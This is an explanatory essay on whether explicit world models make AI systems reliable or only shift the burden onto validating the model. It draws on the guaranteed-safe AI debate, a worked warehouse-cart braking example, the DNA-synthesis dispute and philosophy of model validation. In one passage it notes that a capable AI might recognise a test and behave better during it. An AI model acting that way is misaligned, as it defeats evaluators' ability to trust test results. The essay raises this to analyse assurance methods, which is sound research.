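# Do Explicit World Models Make AI Reliable, or Only Move the Problem to Validating the Model?

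## What a guarantee from an explicit world model says

A world model describes how an environment changes, especially in response to actions. A flight simulator contains one, and so does a chess program that looks several moves ahead. In artificial intelligence, the term covers anything from two equations for a braking robot to a large neural network that predicts the next seconds of a video. A system can use a world model to plan by trying out actions in the model and then carrying out those with the best predicted results.

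The same model also lets people reason about the system before switching it on. A proof covers every case the model allows, including those that no tester would have thought to try. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone cannot give AI systems the kind of assurance that society expects of aircraft and nuclear power plants, and proposes deriving quantitative guarantees from a world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, though it acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

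ARIA, a British public research agency, built a funding programme on the idea. In its original thesis of early 2024, it aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a focus on mathematical tooling and cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) attributed the change to the pace of AI progress. It had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities that the original workflow needed, but came to expect many of them to arrive by default. That is a judgement about where public money helps, and it doesn't settle whether guarantees from world models work.

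### The three parts

Such a guarantee has three parts besides the AI system. The world model, M, describes how the environment responds to actions. The safety specification, φ, states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure, often a computer program, that checks whether the system's policy, π (its rule for choosing actions), meets the specification in the model.

For example, suppose a warehouse cart travels at 2 m/s through aisles where people stand and work. The only fact about braking in its world model is that full braking slows the cart by 2 m/s every second. The specification is that the cart never touches a person, and the policy is to brake fully as soon as a person is 1.5 m ahead. A vehicle with speed v and deceleration b stops in a distance of v²/(2b), which is 4/4, or 1.0 m, for this cart. The cart therefore stops half a metre short of the person, which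 completes the proof.

The proof establishes that if the world behaves as M describes, then policy π satisfies φ. Other verifiers give weaker conclusions, such as an upper bound on the probability that π violates φ, but these depend on the same condition.

The formal definitions in the appendix to Dalrymple and colleagues' paper have the same structure. A policy is a function from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right and may want to keep several. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes that number or narrows it to a range. The system qualifies if the range is permissible. These definitions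 refer only to mathematical objects, not to the real environment. The informal definition in the body of the paper does refer to the environment, since it requires the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. Whether a given model does so is a question of fact about the world, which the verifier cannot answer.

A specification can refer only to what the model represents. The cart's model has positions and speeds, so a specification can forbid collisions but not frightening people. A large part of the approach's appeal is that nobody needs to understand the policy. If the verifier can show that the system's outputs satisfy φ in M, the guarantee holds even when the system is an opaque neural network.

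Roboticists have carried out proofs of this kind on something close to the cart. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, modelled a robot that moves continuously according to differential equations while its controller makes decisions at intervals. They used a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs, to show that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle provided that it changes course or accelerates only when its distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

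v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The first term is the braking distance from above. The second allows for the controller's reaction time. Up to ε seconds may pass before the next decision, and in the worst case the robot spends them accelerating at its maximum rate A and then has to brake from a higher speed. For a robot that moves at 2 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s, the required distance is 1.42 m. The proof keeps A, b and ε symbolic, so it holds for all their values within broad limits, and it also covers a wide class of control algorithms. For moving obstacles, the researchers proved a weaker property (the robot is never in motion when a collision occurs) and had to assume a known upper limit on the obstacles' speed.

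They acknowledge that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), an introduction to the logic behind such proofs, likewise states that a proof about the model implies safety for the physical system only to the extent that the model is adequate.

### Two ways for the model to be wrong

Suppose someone mops the warehouse floor. On the wet surface the cart brakes at 1 m/s² and needs 4/2 = 2.0 m to stop. The policy still allows only 1.5 m, so the cart reaches the person at 1 m/s. The model had the right form but the wrong value for the braking deceleration, an error called *parametric misspecification*.

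If the floor is dry again but the brakes take 0.3 s to grip after the command, the cart travels 0.6 m at full speed before it begins its usual 1.0 m of braking. It needs 1.6 m to stop, ten centimetres more than it has, so it hits the person at about 0.6 m/s. The braking figure of 2 m/s² was correct, but the model had no variable for the delay, and changing the braking figure would not have added one. This is *structural misspecification*: the model lacks a variable, a process or an interaction that matters.

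In both accidents the proof is valid but rests on a false assumption, so a second mathematician checking each step would find no mistake.

Whether an error is a wrong number or a missing process depends on how someone wrote the model down. Mitsch and colleagues included a reaction time, ε, so a delay of 0.3 s where they expected 0.1 s would be a wrong number. With ε at 0.3 s and no acceleration allowed, their formula gives exactly the 1.6 m that the cart needs. This distinction matters in practice because an engineer can see a parameter on the page and ask how sure anyone is of its value, but can't see a process that was left out.

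### Verification, validation and calibration

*Verification* means showing that a policy or program meets its specification relative to a model. This is mathematical work, so someone could do it for the cart without ever entering a warehouse. *Validation* means gathering evidence that the model fits the real environment well enough for its use. For the cart, someone has to load it, drive it down the aisle, brake and take measurements. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), from the same line of robotics research, states that whether a model faithfully represents the effects of control and environment "can only be checked from measurements".

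*Calibration* is a third activity, which people easily confuse with the second. It means adjusting the numbers in a model until the output matches measurements. A calibrated model agrees with the data used to adjust it, but it may still be the wrong model, as the cart with the delayed brakes shows. An engineer who does not know about the delay measures a stopping distance of 1.6 m at 2 m/s. She can make the model reproduce this by lowering the braking figure from 2 to 1.25 m/s², since 4/2.5 is 1.6. This hides a structural error, the missing delay, but only at the speed she tested. For a slow zone with a limit of 1 m/s, the model predicts a stopping distance of 0.40 m, while the real cart needs 0.55 m (0.3 m during the delay and 0.25 m of braking). A rule that keeps slow carts half a metre from people would therefore pass verification in the calibrated model but fail with the real cart.

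Validation also concerns the circumstances in which a model holds. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines verification as showing that a model has a property under stated execution conditions, and validation as comparing those conditions, within stated tolerances, with the ones that held in an experiment. By this account, the cart on the wet floor is outside the conditions of its proof, and the team's first failure was not listing a dry floor as one of them.

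Such omissions seem to be common. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that machine-learned world models often don't include operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints, because their builders aim at prediction. Zou's example is an autonomous vehicle that engineers validated under certain conditions of visibility and sensing, and that must then determine for itself whether those conditions still hold. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, concludes that safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone", since errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation, execution and feedback. For example, the cart could have a perfect braking model but a camera that detects people too late.

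### What makes a model explicit

The cart's model is *explicit*, meaning that it is a stated description of how the environment responds to actions, kept separate from the policy, which chooses the actions. An engineer can use the model to predict how far the cart will travel if it brakes now, and compare the prediction with a measurement, without running the policy. An *emergent* world model is information about the environment that a network learned to encode while training on another task, without anyone writing it or separating it out. The standard example, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites, is Othello-GPT, a language model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found evidence that the network represents the state of the board, although it was trained only to predict the next move.

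The literature often uses "implicit" to mean "emergent", and papers do not always distinguish explicit from implicit models in the same way. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a model explicit if the system runs an internal simulation of future events, and implicit if knowledge sits in learned representations with no simulator. That definition is about mechanism, whereas a guarantee depends on whether someone can access the model separately from the rest of the system. A simulator entangled with the rest of a network could meet the tutorial's definition and still not be separately accessible. *WMLLM* (2026) describes a borderline case, an agent whose policy predicts the relevant outcome before it acts. An outsider can read and score those predictions, but the policy that makes them also picks the action. The agent is designed this way to avoid the extra modelling and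 coordination overhead of a separate model.

An explicit model need not be hand-written. A neural network trained only to predict a robot's next state from its current state and action is explicit if people can run it separately from the policy, even if its weights are unreadable. Machines can also produce more readable models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which represent uncertainty directly in code. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model from experience and also build a symbolic abstraction of it for a verifier to check. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) takes the world model to be a readable program, so that its coherence is "a property you check, not one you infer". Checking a program's coherence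 is an improvement over probing a network for hidden knowledge, but a coherent program can still be wrong about the world, as the cart's braking equation was.

### Six levels of world model

Explicit models vary widely in how much of them people can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the possibilities on a scale from 0 to 5, from unstated assumptions through audited models to formally derived ones. The right-hand column below applies each level to the cart.

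| Level | World model | For the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | A driving network learned from recorded trips, most of them on dry floors |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the cart's motion but offers no readable reasons |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to specific human-made models | A learned spread of theories about floor, load and brakes, with due weight on the textbook equation |
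| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | The same theories after brake engineers have gone through every one |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A braking model derived from the physics of tyre and floor |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never commands more than 2 m/s, whatever happens outside it |

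Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, but level 0 relies on assumptions that nobody has written down, while level 5 makes none. A property guaranteed at level 5 must therefore hold in every possible world, and very few interesting properties do. A limit on the cart's speed commands can, because it concerns only the software's output, but "never touches a person" cannot, because it depends on what that output leads to. One system may mix levels, with rigorous models for its own hardware and looser ones for the people around it.

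Where some methods belong on the scale is debatable. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand to land at level 4 or 5, and programs written by language models at 2, 3 or possibly 4. The cart's equation is hand-written, but it hardly belongs above level 3, because nobody derived its braking figure from the physics of a wet floor. Even a level 4 model still needs measurements. The same researchers note in a footnote that a perfect model of physical dynamics would leave out facts about initial conditions. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which can't be worked out from physics alone. Similarly, the laws of friction can't be used to work out whether someone has just mopped the warehouse aisle.

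The scale ranks approaches by how much safety each would provide "if successfully implemented". It does not cover how anyone would find out whether a level 3 or level 4 model had succeeded, and critics of the approach begin with that question.

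## The argument that reliability is only relocated

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that strong safety guarantees for highly capable AI will require world models. They argue that testing always relies on the assumption that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. This assumption is less likely to hold for capable systems, because a system might recognise a test and behave better during it, and because widespread use of AI will create situations that no tester has seen. Checking outputs isn't enough either, because whether an action harms someone depends on its consequences.

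The same paper concedes that people must then be able to trust the world model. Critics start their argument from that concession.

1. The guarantee is conditional. It establishes that the policy meets the specification if the world model is adequate.
2. The world model may be misspecified.
3. Nothing in the proof shows that it is not.
4. Therefore confidence in the system cannot exceed confidence in the model.

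Hardly anyone disputes that the guarantee is conditional or that a model can be wrong. It is less obvious that a proof can't show that the model is correct, and at least one advocate has written as though it could. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, argues that by Gödel's completeness theorem a formal proof exists of any safety property that a system really has. The theorem states that if a sentence is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be derived from those axioms. The warehouse cart's braking figure is one such axiom. It is false on a wet floor, but the derivation is still valid. Omohundro's broader point, that complex systems are rarely safe by accident and that designers should therefore build them with a proof in mind, doesn't depend on the theorem.

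Attempting a proof can still reveal a missing assumption in a model. The roboticists who proved a property about moving obstacles had to assume a limit on the obstacles' speed, and a team that had forgotten to set one would have found out when the proof failed. But a failed proof exposes only gaps that prevent the property from being proved within the model. The cart's proof succeeded without any mention of a brake delay, so it gave nobody a reason to look for one.

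The conclusion is slightly too strong. The cart is travelling at 2 m/s when it starts braking 1.5 m from a person, so it stops in time at any deceleration above about 1.33 m/s². On a damp floor that allows 1.5 m/s², the model is wrong but the cart still stops in time. A warehouse manager who has watched the cart for a year may also have reasons for confidence that don't depend on the proof. The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that the confidence the *proof* contributes cannot exceed confidence that the model is adequate, meaning close enough to the truth for the proof's conclusion to hold. For the cart, the model is adequate if the brakes grip at once and decelerate it by at least 1.33 m/s².

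### Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. He likes formal verification and wants it included among safety methods, but he criticizes papers that claim too much for it. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification meant to ensure them, the implementation, and reality, and he sees a substantial difficulty in each gap. Someone who offers him a proof relative to a world model still has to convince him that the model matches the real world accurately enough and that the verification is sound. At that point, he says, he would rather they spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking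 why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

Threat modelling also depends on beliefs about the world, most of them unwritten, so the argument applies to it too. Hatfield-Dodds is betting that an hour spent working on those beliefs directly achieves more than an hour spent formalising them. That may well be right for many systems, but the talk includes no comparison of results to support it.

He also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, has far too many weights for verification tools to handle usefully. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the guaranteed-safety paper, largely agrees, but replies that the approach doesn't seek proofs about the weights of large networks. This resolves the objection about weights but not the objection that reliability is only relocated.

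Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the more detailed case. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets that a prover could work from. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the world's initial state, which nobody can collect for most of the threats that worry people. To show the scale of the problem, he cites a 2024 Google brain-mapping project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

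Omohundro disputes the point about rules. Citing the physicist Sean Carroll, he argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience. He says they hold at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. Others in the debate objected that nobody could use those theories to work out how water freezes under pressure without having seen it freeze. They said engineers instead use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and tune them to measurements. Both positions can be right, since the laws may be complete for everyday purposes while the calculations remain out of reach. But a guarantee depends on the calculations, so Dickson's conclusion seems right even if his premise about physics is too sweeping.

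His point about initial conditions is weaker, because a guarantee often needs only a limit on a system's behaviour, not a forecast of it. Omohundro's example is a mass on a spring. Its total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², stays constant, so its displacement x can never exceed √(2E/k). If the spring constant k is 200 N/m and the energy is at most 1 joule, the mass always stays within 10 cm of its resting point, wherever in its swing it began. Such limits are harder to find for more complicated systems, and a sceptic in the same exchange doubted that one this simple exists for complex neural networks. The limit also holds only if nothing outside the model adds energy, for example by pushing the mass.

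### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Both critics use the example of DNA synthesis machines, which laboratories can buy to assemble DNA to order. A malicious person or an AI system might use one to make a dangerous virus. A 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed synthesis machines with provable safety properties. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean that the machine must verify that whatever it makes is safe for humans, and says meeting that requirement would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that people don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

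Dickson reaches the same conclusion by considering what precise prediction would require. He argues that to know how a new virus affects a person, one would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

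Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had not proposed this. They assumed a whitelist of sequences that some authority, such as a biosafety board, has already judged safe. The synthesis machine would have to be provably unable to make anything else, even if an attacker tampered with it. He says anyone with a few thousand dollars can now buy a machine without such a control. One reader of Dickson's essay accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, because the original proposal was for machines that provably cannot synthesise *certain* pathogens, which is a far narrower task than judging arbitrary DNA.

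The accusation is fair in the case of Tegmark and Omohundro, but Dalrymple and colleagues did propose the kind of specification the critics attack. They suggest that in automated medical research a specification could bound the "pathological potency" of the molecules a system identifies. A list of approved sequences cannot do that for a molecule nobody has seen before. Ammann has since sketched another option, which is to compare every protein of a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any of its proteins could help it enter them. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies.

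Much of the quarrel comes from treating these as one proposal. They call for very different world models.

| Specification for the machine | What the world model must describe | What people must still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Makes nothing that could harm a human | Pathogens, human bodies, and what buyers do with the product | Almost all of the relevant biology |
| Makes nothing on a list of known pathogens | The machine and its matching software | That the list is complete and that slightly altered copies still match |
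| Makes only sequences a board has signed | The machine, its tamper sensors and its cryptography | That the board judged correctly and that this machine matches its design |
| Makes no virus able to enter a human cell | How viral proteins interact with those on the cell surface | That errors in the model lead only to needless refusals, and that harm has no other route |

The critics are right that a whitelist moves the hard biological question from the proof to the biosafety board. This is still useful, because committees at biohazard laboratories already make such judgements, and the proof addresses the separate danger that someone ignores the committee. However, the proof establishes less than "safe DNA synthesis" suggests, since a buyer might join two harmless approved fragments into something the board never considered.

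The whitelist also depends on a claim about hardware. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or hidden back door. Safety engineers had raised this before. In *A realistic view of formal verification*, a thread on a mailing list for the profession, Brendan (2022) called the relationship between assured designs and manufactured objects a possibly more subtle threat to the whole project. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, though she grants that the owner must then trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

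A participant in the debate over Dickson's essay argued, using examples from software, that a claim about a device's effects needs a model of everything those effects may reach, not just of the device. A programmer can prove from a model of a controller that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that a program never sets off an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, the programmer would need a model of every such server. Most of the harms that motivate the guaranteed-safety programme are effects on things outside the device.

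### What the objection could mean

Someone who says that world models only relocate the problem may simply mean that the guarantees are conditional. That is true, and all sides accept it. Ammann writes that the guarantees are about a model of the world and that no model represents the world perfectly. Jones (2022) started the mailing-list thread on realism to praise some researchers for admitting that the link between formal models and the real world may be weak. When Thomas (2022) asked him which researchers disagreed, Jones replied that many would agree in private but a surprising number were reluctant to say so in public.

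If Jones is right, the disagreement is partly about how the approach is advertised. Dickson reads the guaranteed-safety literature as promising a failure rate of zero for systems in the physical world. Ammann denies that it promises complete safety, and the paper's definition allows for bounds on probability. Even a sympathetic researcher in the exchange thought "guaranteed" was the wrong word for one layer of protection among several. A less sympathetic critic said that planning for runtime monitors would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. That would follow if the guarantee were unconditional, but if it is conditional, a monitor can check whether the condition still holds.

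A much stronger claim is that the proof gains nothing, because any doubt it removes about the policy is replaced by equal doubt about the model. Simple arithmetic shows that this claim is false in general but true in some important cases.

The claim that matters most for choosing a method is that showing the model is adequate is as hard as showing directly that the system behaves acceptably. If that is true, a team that builds a model, validates it and then proves something from it has done more work than it needed to. Hatfield-Dodds is best understood as making this claim, because his complaint ends with advice about where to spend time. Ammann cautiously disagrees, saying it isn't clear that guaranteed safety needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches do.

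Whether explicit world models only relocate the reliability problem probably depends on the domain, which has made the debate confusing. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't think it is promising for chatbots. One critic complained that advocates cite closed domains like these to argue that guarantees are feasible, then cite powerful general AI to argue that guarantees are needed. The complaint has some force, because a successful proof about a power grid is weak evidence about an AI system that negotiates with people.

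### What the extra zeros buy

Let A stand for "the model is adequate". Harm can occur with an adequate model or with an inadequate one, so

P(harm) = P(harm | A) · P(A) + P(harm | not A) · P(not A).

P(A) and P(harm | not A) are both at most 1. Replacing each of them with 1 can only make the right-hand side larger, which gives

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(not A).

A verifier can reduce the first term, but only validation can reduce the second. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm over a year to 10⁻⁹ if the model is adequate, and the engineers who tested the model estimate a 10⁻³ chance that it is inadequate. The sum is 0.001000001, or about one in a thousand. These figures are invented, and the table varies them.

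| Case | P(harm, if the model is adequate) | P(model inadequate) | Upper bound on P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof, fallible policy | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| Proof to 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻³ |
| Stronger proof, to 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻³ |
| Proof to 10⁻⁹, better validation | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁵ |

The first proof cuts the bound by a factor of eleven, because the policy had been the larger source of risk. The stronger proof lowers it by a negligible amount, so any further improvement has to come from validation rather than from more work on the proof.

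Dickson describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out certain internal software faults in the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. By his account, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. He emphasizes the other four-fifths, which verification doesn't address. But if verification had removed all the software failures and changed nothing else, the failure rate would have fallen from about 50% to about 40%, a reduction most mission planners would value.

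The bound can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every inadequate model leads to harm. If only one in a hundred does, the second term in the example shrinks from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. Safety margins and fallback systems make harm from an inadequate model less likely, while a planner that searches for actions the model wrongly favours makes it more likely.

A more serious weakness is that the verifier computes the 10⁻⁹, but the 10⁻³ is a person's judgement of how likely the model is to lack something important. Nobody has a routine method for telling whether that probability is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, so a result given to nine decimal places may depend on an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

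Dalrymple and colleagues give a related calculation in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe in the model over n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the cart's controller decides ten times a second, or 288,000 times in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only about a 75% chance that the whole shift will be safe. To raise that to 99.9%, the team would need ε to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, and would need good reason to believe that figure. The footnote assumes that the bound on ε is already justified. Dalrymple and colleagues intend the calculation as a very simple example of how doubt about a model can carry over into the guarantee, but it also shows how demanding the empirical half of the work becomes when the guarantee must cover many steps.

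### The reply that every method has assumptions

The main reply to the critics is that their argument applies to any strategy for making AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues say that every such strategy relies on beliefs about the real world that could be false, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit".

Testing bears them out, because the two-term bound applies there too, with "the conditions of use match the conditions of the test" in place of "the model is adequate". In the paper's own example, an autonomous car drives a million miles without needing its safety driver, and the testers infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. (Even that is generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of completing the test without one. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles.) The inference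 also assumes that driving conditions stay the same. If other drivers grow used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the figure no longer applies, even though the car hasn't changed.

The reply therefore refutes the view that only world models depend on assumptions, but it doesn't show that both approaches' assumptions are equally likely to be true. A team that brakes a real cart thousands of times in a warehouse assumes that the next month will resemble the last one, while a team that works from equations assumes that its description of the floor, load and brakes is accurate. The tests would have included the effect of the 0.3-second brake delay even if nobody had thought of brake delays, whereas the equations cover speeds and distances that nobody tried. Each team could therefore be wrong about cases the other gets right.

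Dalrymple and colleagues go further. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, they write, then it is presumably impossible to ensure this at all. That claim is close to a tautology if only a proof counts as ensuring, but the conclusion doesn't follow if a long track record also counts. Passengers trusted experienced ship's pilots on the strength of their records long before anyone could model a tidal estuary.

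They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. Perhaps so, but a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might carry out, which requires a more broadly accurate model than carrying out one plan does. The system's knowledge could also be spread through a network in a form no one can extract or audit.

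Stating an assumption doesn't by itself make it more likely to be true, but it lets people challenge, check or enforce it. Writing "the floor is dry" in the cart's documentation lets a cleaner object, an engineer fit a moisture sensor, or a manager forbid mopping during shifts. The manager's response turns an assumption about the warehouse into a rule for running it. Omohundro similarly argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design the ones they need so that verification is possible. People can sometimes make the model true where they control the environment, but not where it depends on the weather or on strangers.

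A model makes explicit only the assumptions that someone wrote down. The cart's model also depended on the brakes gripping at once, the wheels being round and no pallet covering the sensor, but nobody had written down these assumptions. A reviewer can't check everything a model omits, because the list is endless. She has to guess which omissions matter and check those, and scientists who work with models know from long experience that such guesses can be wrong.

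## What the sciences have learned about validating models

Around 1990, American regulators had to decide whether nuclear waste buried at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would stay out of the groundwater. Nobody could test this by experiment, so they relied on computer models, which the agencies involved wanted "validated". The Department of Energy defined this as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can determine this for any model of a natural system. Their examples come from hydrology and geochemistry, but they add that the same is no doubt true of "many biological, economic, and artificial intelligence models".

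### Why nobody can show that a model of nature is true

Oreskes and colleagues use "verify" in its dictionary sense, to establish truth, which is stronger than the sense engineers use. They argue that people can verify a statement in this sense only within a closed system, such as a proof in logic, where nothing from outside can interfere. They illustrate an open system with a scientist who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise her paper. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was sincere, but it was incomplete because it didn't allow for such an event.

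The same kind of surprise can happen with a model of an aquifer (a body of rock or sediment that holds water). The modeller needs to know how easily water passes through every part of the ground, but has measurements from only a few boreholes. Drilling many more could change the flow she wants to measure, and measuring everywhere would mean digging up the whole region. The measurements also depend on assumptions. For instance, geochemists often assume that rock and water have reached chemical equilibrium because they lack data on how fast the reactions happen.

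Different models can also fit the same data. Suppose groundwater flows 10 km to a river and its level falls by 20 m on the way. Darcy's law, the standard equation for flow through porous ground, gives the flow through each metre of the aquifer's width as

q = T × (fall in level ÷ distance) = 0.002 T,

where T measures how readily the aquifer carries water. With T at 500 m² per day, 1 m³ of water passes each day. With T at 1,000 m² per day and twice as much water entering the aquifer, 2 m³ passes. Both models reproduce every water level between the hills and the river, so someone who has measured only levels can't choose between them. But they differ by a factor of two over how much water there is, and over how far a new well would lower the levels around it.

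Errors in a model can also cancel each other out, and Oreskes and colleagues point out that often nobody can tell when they have. A correct prediction therefore doesn't prove a model right. Suppose a model predicts that the water level will fall by 3 m, and it does. Concluding that the model is right would commit the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*, because a wrong model could have made the same prediction. Oreskes and colleagues accept that many and varied successes make a model more likely to be right, but they consider such confirmation always partial.

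Oreskes and colleagues especially criticize a common way of testing models in hydrology. Hydrologists often divide their data into two parts, adjust the model until it matches the first, and then compare it with the second, which some textbooks call verification. According to one of those textbooks, models almost always need more adjustment at this point. A model that needs it has failed the test, and readjusting it turns the second part into more calibration data. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had proposed that science aims for empirically adequate theories, which agree with what people observe, whether or not they are true. Oreskes and colleagues say that repeatedly readjusted models have only a "forced empirical adequacy", because the modellers produced the agreement themselves. The same is true of the warehouse cart's model once an engineer lowers its braking figure until the predicted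 stopping distance matches the measured one.

Other hydrologists thought this line of argument went too far. Andréassian (2023), in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, recounts a dispute that began two years before the paper by Oreskes and colleagues. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, had called validation "a futile objective". Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied that nobody seriously doubts the conservation of mass, and that Darcy's law holds in nearly every application. They argued that the uncertainty lies in the layout of the ground and the numbers that describe it, and that testing a model on data not used to build it can increase confidence in both. Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that checking old predictions was useful but still objected to the word "validation". Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water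 models*, wrote that calling a model valid gives the public an impression of correctness that few modellers would claim.

The two sides therefore disagreed more about terminology than about practice. De Marsily's reply also bears on whether known physics is enough for a guarantee. The laws of groundwater flow are simple and almost undisputed, yet predictions can still be badly wrong because the properties of the ground at a particular site are hard to determine. This supports Dickson's side of the argument more than Omohundro's.

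The logical argument alone isn't enough to determine which models deserve trust, because by its standard nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, including those behind bridges that have stood for a century. A useful standard must be one that only some models meet.

### Validating a model for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, proposes such a standard. She recommends testing the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. She sees little point in asking whether the data confirm the model as a whole, because modellers deliberately simplify and idealise, and so usually know from the start that their models are false. Calling a model "confirmed" can also lead people to trust results that nobody has tested.

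Parker distinguishes two notions of adequacy:

- A model is adequate in an *instance* of use if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. If a climate scientist uses a model to ask whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950 and gets the right answer, the model was adequate in that instance, even if it would often mislead her about other changes in the climate.
- A model is adequate for a *type* of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether a storm will raise the sea above set danger levels within 48 hours.

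A safety guarantee needs the second kind. If a cart stopped in time yesterday, its braking model was adequate in that instance, but this is little evidence that the model will be adequate tomorrow.

In Parker's account, a model has to suit five things together: the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. For the storm model, the target is the sea along a stretch of coast, and the users are trained forecasters. The method is their standard procedure, the circumstances include working computers and a climate like today's, and the goal is a correct warning. A change in any of these can make an adequate model inadequate. For example, a simplification in a model might amplify the errors typical of one method of estimating starting conditions, even though the model would work well with another method. A planner that searches a model for the best-scoring action is a new user,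 so introducing one can also make the model inadequate.

So validating a model for one use does not validate it for another. Either aquifer model would be adequate for mapping today's water levels, but at most one could be adequate for deciding how much a town may pump. The cart's adjusted braking figure worked at 2 m/s but failed at 1 m/s. Readers therefore learn little from being told that a world model is "validated" unless they also know what it is for, who will use it and under what conditions.

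Parker describes several ways to collect the evidence. The most direct is to use the model repeatedly for its purpose and count the successes. This isn't always possible. For example, engineers need to know whether a model correctly predicts how radioactive material would spread from a reactor before any breach happens. They can test the model on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor. They can also test components separately, perhaps requiring in advance that one component's results stay within 5% of measured values.

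An evaluator can sometimes rule out a model for a given purpose by reading it, without running it. For example, a climate model with a "slab" ocean, which has no internal currents, can't be used to study how ocean currents will change. This is an advantage of models that people can read, but evaluators will find only the omissions they think to look for.

Combining the evidence into a verdict is harder. Parker discusses a 2014 study of a model for planning flood protection and water supply in the Rhine delta. The study asked a series of questions about the model's design and performance, answered yes to each, and concluded that the model was fit for its purpose. It did not explain why those answers together were sufficient, and Parker says philosophers still have work to do on this step.

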